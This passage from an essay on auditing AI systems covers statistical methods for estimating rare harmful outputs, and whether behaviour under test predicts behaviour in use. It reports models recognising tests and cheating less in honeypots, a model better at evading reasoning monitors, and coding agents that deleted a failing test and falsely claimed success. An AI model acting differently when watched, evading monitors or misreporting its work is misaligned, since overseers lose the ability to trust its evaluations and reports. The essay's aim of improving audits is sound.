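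*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two jobs exploration and estimation. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which is about models reciting text, reliably estimating a small probability takes orders of magnitude more samples than seeing the output once. If an output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each sample, 30,000 samples have a 95 per cent chance of including it, but estimating its probability to within 10 per cent takes about 3.8 million samples.

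### Testing where failures are likely

Suppose a filter marks 1 per cent of the chatbot's prompts as touching on weapons, poisons or hacking. The developer draws 30,000 marked prompts at random from the logs and finds 6 harmful answers, or 1 in 5,000. Since marked prompts are 1 per cent of the total, they account for about 2 harmful answers per million prompts of all kinds. If the developer had drawn 30,000 prompts from the whole log, it would probably have found no harmful answers among the marked ones.

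This targeted testing is stratified selection with most of the tests in one group. It gives a good estimate of the failures the developer expected, but does little to rule out unexpected failures among the other 99 per cent of prompts. If the developer also tests 30,000 of these unmarked prompts and finds no failures, the upper bound for that group is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the limit.

If the developer could prove that unmarked prompts never cause a failure, 30,000 answers to marked prompts without a failure would be enough to put an upper bound of 1 in a million on the overall failure rate.

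Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, tried this on a much narrower question. Using 23,735 short passages of text, they estimated how often a random change to one weight in the last layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would alter the model's next-token prediction. Many changes can't alter it, because the predicted token's lead over its rivals is too large for a change to one weight to overturn. Eamaz and Soltanalian proved this for 82 to 96.5 per cent of the cases, depending on the version of the test, and sampled only from the rest.

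If a share *s* of the cases is proved safe, the tester multiplies the failure rate in the remaining cases by 1 − *s* to get the overall rate. This also shrinks the random error, so for rare failures the number of queries needed falls by a fraction of about *s*. In the experiment, it fell by 82 to 97 per cent for the same expected squared error.

The 95 per cent upper bounds improved much less, by a factor of 1.1 to 4.6. The improvement was smallest in the largest samples because the bound there is already close to the true rate. Eamaz and Soltanalian didn't measure whether the method saved time once the proofs were included. Proving something about one weight in the last layer is also far easier than proving something about 99 per cent of what users might type.

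### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deliberately makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Each result gets a weight:

weight = probability in real use / probability in the test

The tester adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of tests.

Suppose a chatbot answers one particular dangerous question with "Sorry" 999 times in 1,000 and with "Sure" once. One in ten of the "Sure" answers is harmful, so the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester alters the chatbot so that it starts with "Sure" half the time, and collects 1,000 answers. About 500 start with "Sure", and about 50 of those are harmful. Each has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is

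50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

which is the right answer. The random error is about 14 per cent of the estimate. Plain sampling would need roughly 530,000 answers to do as well.

The method can fail badly if the altered chatbot rarely produces some kinds of failure. Suppose 1 in 5,000 of the "Sorry" answers is also harmful, perhaps because the chatbot apologises and then explains anyway. The true rate is now about 3 in 10,000. There is a 90 per cent chance that the tester's 500 "Sorry" answers will include none of these failures, and the estimate will then stay near 1 in 10,000. If the answers include one, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to 21 in 10,000. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many repeated tests, but the tester usually runs only one.

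### Tail risks in real models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to five fairly small models. They first asked every model 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each, without using tricks to get around its training. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6 per cent of the questions harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the questions.

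To make failures more common, Angell and colleagues altered the models' activations, the numbers a network calculates between its input and its output. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then removed part of it, which made the models comply more often.

If the altered model differs too much from the original, a few answers get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. One remedy was to use the altered model for only the first few tokens and the original model for the rest. The later tokens are then sampled with their original probabilities, so they don't change the weight.

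The method's estimates generally matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts, and the reduction in answers was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. If 10,000 plain samples contain 10 harmful answers, the true rate could be from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out questions for which plain sampling found no harmful answers, so their smallest estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are unchecked. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and its results depend on a language model that judges which answers are harmful.

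Each estimate applies to one exact wording, and rewording a question can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For Microsoft's Phi-4, rewording one question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19 per cent. Plain sampling on a subset of 100 questions showed the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11 per cent of the original questions and 61 per cent of the worst rewordings. An auditor who wants to estimate the rate users will encounter therefore has to sample the questions as well as the answers.

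### Reaching a rare failure in steps

When a failure has milder versions, a tester can estimate how often it happens by starting with the mildest and measuring how often each version leads to the next. Suppose 1 in 10 prompts gets a reply of more than 1,000 words, 1 in 10 of those gets more than 2,000, 1 in 10 of those more than 4,000, and 1 in 10 of those more than 8,000. The chance of a reply over 8,000 words is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

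The tester starts with 100 random prompts and keeps the ten with the longest replies. The tester then makes small random changes to those ten to produce new prompts, keeping a change only if the reply is still over the current length threshold. Once there are 100 prompts again, the tester raises the threshold and repeats the process. Four sets of 100 are enough here, whereas plain sampling would need about 100,000 prompts to find ten such replies.

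Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to study overlong and repetitive replies from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' weights. To know how probable each prompt was, they generated the prompts from random numbers, using another model's vocabulary. Real users don't write that way, and Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

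The method also needs slightly bad replies for the tester to start from. There may be none if a model behaves perfectly until a prompt contains a secret password.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict failures from near-failures. They first measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced a bad answer may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, and that probability can measure how close the query is to failing.

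Then they estimate how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and assume that for the most dangerous queries the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

In the following example, the tester observes the first two rows and forecasts the others:

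| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

At each step, the score rises by about 0.41, which means the exponent in 10⁻⁶ shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4 to 2.7 and so on.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the chance that each of four models would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which is much quicker to calculate than the chance of any harmful reply. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest chance that would occur among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

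The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If these figures describe the same set of forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by an average factor of roughly 3,000 or more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72 per cent of the time.

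A smaller experiment used repeated sampling to measure how often Claude 3.5 Haiku gave useful instructions, whatever the wording. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

### Later tests of the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in a dataset of real user messages to chatbots. They measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

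They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the test set includes the kinds of query that will be worst in deployment. In one of their experiments, an agent had to cross a grid, and about 0.15 per cent of the grids contained traps. A test set of 96 grids would include no traps 87 per cent of the time, and a line fitted to those results could not predict how the agent would behave on grids with traps. A deployment set of 1,920 grids would include about three such grids on average.

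Angell and colleagues got better results when they used their own estimates to predict the worst of a larger set of queries. But they split 7,725 reworded questions at random, so almost every original question had rewordings in both the test set and the deployment set. That split removes the problem Schwarzer and Niekum identified.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. In one run without their usual safeguards, however, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. An auditor should therefore check the failure rate a forecast predicts as well as its accuracy.

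### Calculating a probability from inside the model

All the methods described so far rely on observing the model's outputs. In principle, someone with access to its activations could calculate the probability of an output that has never occurred.

A language model gives every possible next token a score and outputs the token with the highest score. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the model never outputs a particular unwanted token, whose score is on average 10 points below the highest score among the other tokens, with a standard deviation of 2. If this gap follows a bell curve, the model will output the unwanted token only when the gap is at least five standard deviations smaller than average, which happens about once in 3.5 million prompts.

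That figure comes from the far end of a curve that was fitted to data near its middle. If the standard deviation were 2.2 instead of 2, the probability would be nearly ten times higher. If the gap didn't follow a bell curve, the estimate could be wrong by much more.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses this calculation as a simple baseline. Its main activation method splits the model's final activations into two parts and assumes the parts vary independently, so it can combine the first part from one prompt with the second part from any other. With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them in which the unwanted token scores highest. The estimate will be wrong if the two parts tend to be extreme on the same prompts, or are never extreme together.

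Wu and Hilton tested their methods on models with one, two and four layers, using artificial prompts and treating a single token as the rare event. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and measuring them took about 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of prompt. Importance sampling over prompts did best, and the activation methods also did better than plain sampling.

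That ranking may have depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Before comparing the estimates, they adjusted each one with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. The method of recombining activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

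Parulekar and Liu's own method raises a threshold step by step, as in the example of long replies, but changes the activations instead of the prompts. Its estimates were usually closer to the truth but varied more. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older activation method scored better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the older method for the same reason.

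These results are still far from applying to a commercial chatbot. The models are tiny, and "the next token is *x*" is a much simpler event than "the answer would help someone commit a crime". *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that outperforms sampling without drawing any samples, but only for a simple type of network with random, untrained weights.

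### Starting from a cautious prior

Bayesian methods combine test results with earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini showed that this earlier evidence can dominate the result. Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this by requiring very little prior information from the assessor and using worst-case assumptions for the rest.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes its use for driverless cars. The assessor might say only that the failure rate is below *g* with probability *θ*. Many different beliefs fit that statement, so the method uses the one that makes the final conclusion weakest. If the system is good, its failure rate is exactly *g*. If it's bad, its rate is just above the limit *p*, where it is hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* uses without a failure, the probability that the system meets the limit is then at least

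*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose the limit on the chatbot's failure rate is 1 in a million, and the assessor gives some probability that the true rate is below 1 in 10 million.

| Probability before testing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million | Probability of meeting the limit after 3 million clean answers | Clean answers needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 8.4 million |
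| 10% | 62% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 94% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 99.3% | 830,000 |
| 95% | 99.6% | None |

The method reduces testing only if the assessor starts with high confidence. Someone who was already 95 per cent sure wouldn't need to test at all, while a sceptic would remain unconvinced after three million answers without a failure. It is hard to see what could justify a starting confidence of 90 per cent for a large language model.

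The prior matters even more for predictions about the future. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the lowest probability of future failure-free operation over a collection of priors. In a simple case, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and beforehand there was a 50 per cent chance that it contained no faults. Whatever its failure rate would be if it did contain faults, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is at least 83 per cent, and the chance of a million is at least just over 50 per cent. If every failure rate had seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance of a million clean hours would be about 0.1 per cent. Almost all of the difference comes from assuming that the program might have no faults.

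These calculations also treat each use as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops that assumption, but the assessor must then also say how likely it is that one failure makes the next more or less probable.

Conservative methods may be most useful for deciding how fast to expand a fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a small fleet and uses each period of safe driving to justify a larger one, so that few people are exposed to the risk while the evidence is weak. Related work reuses evidence from one software version for the next, but only under assumptions about whether the new version is an improvement.

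### What an auditor could claim

| Method | A claim it could support | What could make the claim wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | This prompt can produce a harmful answer | The judge is mistaken about the answer |
| Targeted testing, with the rest proved safe | At 95% confidence, at most 1 prompt in a million from this log fails | The proof doesn't cover every prompt left out |
| Importance sampling | This question gets a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries | The altered model rarely produces some kinds of harmful answer |
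| Working up in steps | On this artificial set of prompts, about 1 reply in 10,000 is far too long | Some failures have no milder version nearby |
| Tail forecast | The worst of a million similar queries will probably fail about once in 15 tries | The line bends, or the test set lacks a dangerous kind of query |
| Calculation from activations | This small model picks this token about once in a billion prompts | The activations don't have the assumed shape |
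| Conservative Bayesian inference | Given this prior, the rate is below the limit with 95% probability | The prior is too optimistic |

Only targeted testing and conservative Bayesian inference lead directly to an upper limit on the chatbot's overall failure rate, the kind of claim the developer wanted. But targeted testing requires a proof that nobody can yet supply for a chatbot, and the Bayesian method requires a prior that would be hard to defend.

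The tail forecast is more useful as a warning than as assurance. If it predicts that the worst of a million queries will often fail, the developer can delay the release and look for that query. The auditor should rely less on a forecast that no query will often fail, because the forecast was too low for all eleven of Schwarzer and Niekum's models.

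## Whether behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use

Every calculation so far depends on the assumption that the unchecked items come from the same process as the checked ones. For last year's invoices, random selection is enough to ensure this. The company had finished processing them before the auditor arrived, so selecting an invoice cannot change whether a manager approved it.

A system that is still running may behave differently in use than it did under test, either because the testing itself affected its behaviour or because the system or its surroundings changed afterwards. A larger sample helps in neither case, because it only measures the tested behaviour more precisely.

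### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators measured exhaust emissions by running a car on rollers in a laboratory, at speeds set by a published schedule. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software tracked steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched the laboratory test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

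The US Environmental Protection Agency made the case public in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. An auditor who picked 59 of them at random and ran them on rollers would have seen them pass. Testing all 11 million the same way would have removed the sampling risk but still produced the wrong result.

The software applied the same rule every time, and auditors rely on that kind of consistency when they test an automated control only once. The rule, however, depended on whether the car was in a laboratory.

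In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University found a gap between laboratory and road emissions by testing only three diesel cars. They fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had met the emissions limit on rollers at a Californian state laboratory, but on the road they exceeded it by 5 to 35 times.

### When a model recognises the test

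Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Recognising a test may change how the model behaves. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, but a language model can learn to do this in training.

Suppose the hospital's assistant fails in 5 per cent of real conversations, but recognises 80 per cent of test conversations as tests and never fails in those. Its failure rate under test is then 0.2 × 5, or 1 per cent. A sample of 59 test conversations will contain no failures 55 per cent of the time, compared with 4.8 per cent if the assistant failed as often under test as in use. With 6,000 test conversations, the auditor would expect about 60 failures and calculate an upper bound of about 1.2 per cent, which is about a quarter of the rate that patients experience.

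The arithmetic is the same as for a checker who catches one failure in five. But an auditor can measure how many failures a checker misses by planting known ones, and has no equally simple way to measure how many tests a model has recognised.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by MATS and Apollo Research in which even models that are now old, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, distinguished tests from real use nearly as well as people did, though they tended to overestimate how likely a test was. Recognising a test makes a sample misleading only if the model then behaves differently. An auditor can check this by keeping the task the same while changing what the model believes about its situation.

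### Transluce's experiment with users' names

In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues did this with the user's identity in *User awareness in frontier models*, a paper from the non-profit AI research lab Transluce. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can put the user's email address in the text the model reads.

Researchers assembled 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, ordinary names paired with the same employers, celebrities such as Usain Bolt, and synthetic members of the American public. They gave the model the same tasks under every identity, with about 100 items per task. The model had to say what it would do in an ethical dilemma and how sure it was, estimate its chance of solving a hard exam question, grade an answer, or respond to a borderline harmful request. The identity of the person asking was irrelevant to all of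 the tasks.

The effects were small on average. Compared with the general public, the well-known AI people lowered the model's confidence that it would act as it had said by 1.4 percentage points. They lowered its estimated chance of solving the exam questions by 1.5 points, and its grades by 0.11 out of 10. With so many trials, differences of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance. The rate of outright refusals hardly changed.

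Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own actions fell by 5 points, and it was suspicious of borderline requests 7.3 points less often. It was suspicious of such requests 14 points more often when the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results imply nothing about the people named.

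They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the stated confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. No model's confidence rose significantly. In a full repeat of the experiment on GLM-5.2, safety researchers again produced most of the largest shifts, but Askell ranked only 45th.

The models' written reasoning rarely showed any of this. In the main experiment, another model searched 14,066 trials and found mentions of a possible evaluation in 1.5 per cent and of the user's identity in 0.8 per cent. Only summaries of the reasoning were available for the two Claude models in that experiment. Mentions of the user were more common in older models' reasoning. They appeared in 30 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces, compared with under 3 per cent for the latest Claude and GPT models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was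 an exception at 63 per cent.

The experiment measured awareness of the user, which is related to but distinct from recognising a test. Most of the tasks also measured the model's opinions of itself or of other answers, which may not predict its actions. A shift of 1.4 points in stated confidence would not overturn the hospital's audit.

The result is more useful as advice on setting up a test. Many tests of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) use invented people and companies, so they cannot show how the model treats someone it recognises. An auditor who logs in with an address at a well-known AI organisation may also see slightly different behaviour from what the public gets, because even the ordinary names with AI employers shifted the results in the same direction, though by less.

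### Honeypots and GPT-6.2 Astra

Directly mentioning a test had a much larger effect in a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

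An auditor who ran only the version with that line would have underestimated the rate without it by a factor of nearly five. Peralice calls the results very tentative, as the experiment took a couple of days and the comparison covers only one environment. Even 34 per cent may not be the rate in real work, because the model may have recognised some of the unlabelled runs as tests too. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an exploitable flaw, which suggests a low honeypot score is weak evidence about other kinds of cheating.

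OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did very well on a honeypot test. The researchers gave it difficult hacking problems whose goal was to retrieve a hidden "flag", and left a second flag in the software running the test. Astra never went after the second flag, whereas another OpenAI model, Sol, did so most of the time. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in at least half of the runs, Astra's reasoning discussed how it would be graded.

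OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning "metagaming", a broad term for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the scenario. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, but it makes a clean result ambiguous, since the model may have no inclination to cheat or may have noticed that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, concluded that because the model showed so much evaluation awareness, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", the news site Transformer reported. In a later addition to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its own account of its testing, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

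OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. According to the highlights quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed similarly on most alignment tests. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That would follow if recognising a test hides failures. In the hospital example, a 1 per cent failure rate under test implies a 2 per cent rate in use if the model recognises half of the tests, and 5 per cent if it recognises four-fifths. But finding "more signs" of awareness doesn't show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so GPT-6.2 Astra may be as well behaved as its scores suggest.

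### How financial auditors deal with deception

Financial auditors have always had to examine people who know they are being audited. International standards require auditors to make some of their work unpredictable, because staff who remember last year's audit would otherwise know where to hide things. For example, an auditor might test a balance that would normally be too small to check, or visit a branch that had no reason to expect it.

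Surprise visits make it harder to stage evidence. An auditor may count cash without notice, or count the stock at several warehouses on the same day so that nobody can move goods between them to be counted twice.

Auditors also ask outsiders to confirm what the company has told them. They write directly to a bank or a customer, who should reply directly to them. In 1939, American accountants made it normal practice to confirm customers' debts and attend stock counts, after the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. A confirmation is only as reliable as its source. In 2003, Bank of America announced that a letter confirming almost €4 billion in an account of the Italian dairy company Parmalat was a forgery.

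Unpredictable procedures work well against a developer that might try to game an audit. If the auditor keeps the test prompts secret and changes them each time, the developer cannot train its model to pass them.

Surprise tests are less effective on a model than on a dishonest manager. The manager needs time to move stock or forge papers, but Volkswagen's software detected test conditions as the test ran, so a car tested unannounced on the same rollers would have passed too. A model likewise receives the whole test prompt before it answers, so the auditor has to disguise the test as ordinary use.

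Outside confirmation carries over more easily. The hospital's auditor already compares reported orders with the pharmacy's records. This comparison catches false reports even if the assistant expected an audit, but only in the conversations the auditor reads.

### Sampling real use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to look beyond test environments and "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking" (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is unconvinced by random sampling of real interactions because he thinks it does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

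Transluce's study *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents. About 2 per cent of the sessions, or roughly 170, contained a severe case of overselling success, and a similar share contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the whole set. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own traffic, so the rates may not hold for other users, but nobody staged the tasks.

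Steinhardt's objection still applies. Suppose the hospital's assistant gives dangerous advice whenever a manufacturer recalls a medicine. If there was no recall in October, clinicians could read all 10,000 conversations without finding the problem. A purpose-built test could reveal it before any patient asked. Auditors also can't sample real use of a model that hasn't been released.

Chiodo's approach is better for estimating how often a system fails now, and no number of artificial tests can replace it, but it gives little protection against failures that have yet to happen. An auditor who needs both an estimate of current failures and protection against new ones could build tests from real messages, changing only the detail of interest, such as the name of a recalled medicine.

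The auditor could also check whether the test setting itself affects the assistant's behaviour. To do this, the auditor would send unaltered opening messages from the log to the same version of the assistant in the test environment, and compare its first replies with those in the log. If 2 per cent of the logged replies fail but only 0.5 per cent of the test replies do, something about the test is changing the behaviour. Comparing roughly 860 replies of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, even if the model never mentions the test in its reasoning.

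### How drift uses up the tolerable rate

A system that behaves the same under test as in use can still get worse afterwards. For instance, patients may start asking about a new drug, or the hospital may change its booking rules without updating the assistant.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies this problem for models that decide which payments a bank can approve without human review. The bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only weeks later, when the customer disputes it, so its evidence is always somewhat out of date. Deng's rule subtracts an allowance for drift from the failure rate the bank can tolerate, and the sample must then show that the failure rate is within this stricter limit.

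Suppose the hospital can tolerate a 1 per cent failure rate, and the rate could have risen by up to 0.5 percentage points since the sample. The sample must then show that the rate was no more than 0.5 per cent at the time. Without drift, the auditor needs 299 clean conversations for 95 per cent confidence. With it, the auditor needs

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.005) = 597.6

or 598 conversations. The sample grows quickly as the allowance approaches the limit:

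| Possible drift, in percentage points | Limit the sample must support | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 299 |
| 0.25 | 0.75% | 398 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.75 | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0% | No sample is enough |

In the last row, even a system that never failed during the test could have reached the limit since.

Deng also proves that some assumption about drift is unavoidable. Suppose two banks have identical records up to today, but every payment the model approves today is honest at one bank and fraudulent at the other. If nothing limits how far today's payments can differ from past ones, no calculation based on the old records can tell the banks apart.

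The auditor therefore has to base the allowance on other knowledge, such as how much the failure rate moved in earlier years, and should set it before seeing the results. An allowance that is too small weakens the guarantee, though too large a one wastes effort. If the auditor allows for 0.1 points a month, the true drift is 0.2 points a month, and the evidence is five months old, the guaranteed limit is 1.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

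### Setting an expiry date

The same calculation shows how long a result lasts. Suppose the limit is again 1 per cent and the failure rate could rise by at most 0.1 percentage points a month. A clean sample of 299 leaves no room for drift, so its result expires almost immediately. The result from a clean sample of 598 lasts five months, and the result from one of 1,197 lasts seven and a half. No sample, however large, gives a result that lasts ten months, because by then drift alone could bring the failure rate to 1 per cent.

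Checking some conversations every month is usually better than checking many at once. If clinicians read 100 a month and find no failures, the auditor can combine several months of results. Three months give an upper bound of about 1 per cent from the sample, plus 0.15 points for drift because the conversations are on average a month and a half old. The total, about 1.15 per cent, is over the limit. Eight months give 0.37 per cent plus 0.4 points, or about 0.77 per cent, which is under the limit. Beyond about eight months, drift adds more to the total than the larger sample removes, and by seventeen months the total is over the limit again.

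These figures are for one decision. If the auditor decides again every month, the 5 per cent risk must be split across all the decisions. In a simple version of Deng's method, the first decision gets about 3 percentage points of the risk, the second 0.8 and the third 0.3, so later decisions need larger samples.

Frequent checking also takes up staff time. Deng simulated audits on three financial datasets. With no allowance for drift, the rule let the models handle 67 to 84 per cent of cases automatically. Too little checking delayed that automation, but too much eventually increased the total workload.

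### Checking again after an update

A monthly allowance suits gradual change, but a software update can change behaviour suddenly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. SecureBio, an outside tester, asked the model for help evading biological screening. With OpenAI's separate safety filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

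The variants used the same underlying model with different safeguards, so changing the safeguards was enough to reverse the result. SecureBio received its updated versions on 6 November, eleven days after testing began. A sample from the early variant, however large, would have been useless for describing the later one. (With the full production safeguards on, every variant refused.)

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse automatically when an important condition no longer does. They would schedule thorough reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's management, and trigger additional reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest, including the model's behaviour and its settings. (Their highest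 level of assurance would also rule out material deception by the company.)

The hospital's plan already has triggers of this kind, and the auditor doesn't have to repeat every test each time one occurs. A change to the booking system, for example, requires new tests of bookings, but a new model version puts every earlier result in doubt.

Some monitoring takes almost no effort. Software can count the share of messages about symptoms each day and alert the auditor if it jumps, for example during a flu outbreak. But the failure rate can change even when the mix of messages is stable, because the assistant may be giving worse answers to the same questions, so someone still has to check a sample of the answers.

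Suppose clinicians read 200 random conversations every four weeks and investigate if four or more fail. If the true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, this will cause a false alarm about once in four years. If an update raises the rate to 3 per cent, they will have an 85 per cent chance of noticing within the first four weeks. At 10,000 conversations a month, nearly 300 patients will have had a failed conversation by then, so the hospital also needs to test an update before releasing it.

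## Combining samples with other evidence

Reading 200 conversations every four weeks gives the hospital only modest assurance, and financial auditors often check far fewer items than that. They can do this because the sample is only one of several reasons to believe the accounts. The company's own controls should have caught many errors before the auditors arrived, and the auditors also compare the totals with the figures they expect. They need a sample of a few dozen items only to look for errors that got past both checks. Each sample also covers only one account, and the opinion on the whole company draws on many such samples.

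### The audit risk formula

PCAOB sets out the relationship in an appendix to its sampling standard:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

The formula applies to one account and one claim about it, such as the claim that the customers' debts are real. An "error" here means a misstatement as large as the tolerable misstatement.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AR, audit risk | The chance that an error is still there, undetected, after all the audit work | 5% |
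| IR, inherent risk | The chance that an error would arise if the company had no controls | 100% |
| CR, control risk | The chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it | 50% |
| AP, analytical procedures risk | The chance that the auditor's comparisons and other tests miss it, given that the controls did | 30% |
| TD, test of details risk | The chance that the sample misses it, given that everything else did | To be calculated |

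The auditor chooses the audit risk, judges the next three figures, and solves for the last:

TD = 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33

Suppose 1,000 accounts would each contain an error if nobody checked them. The companies' controls prevent or correct 500 of the errors. The auditors' comparisons catch 70 per cent of the rest, leaving 150, and the samples miss a third of those. Fifty of the 1,000 accounts, or 5 per cent, still contain an error.

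A $50,000 limit on the $1 million account gives a tolerable rate of 5 per cent. With a 33 per cent allowed risk, the zero-failure formula gives ln(0.33) / ln(0.95) = 21.6, so the auditor needs 22 selections instead of 59.

PCAOB's appendix lists the allowed risk for several combinations, all with an audit risk of 5 per cent and an inherent risk of 100 per cent. At a 5 per cent tolerable rate, they give these sample sizes:

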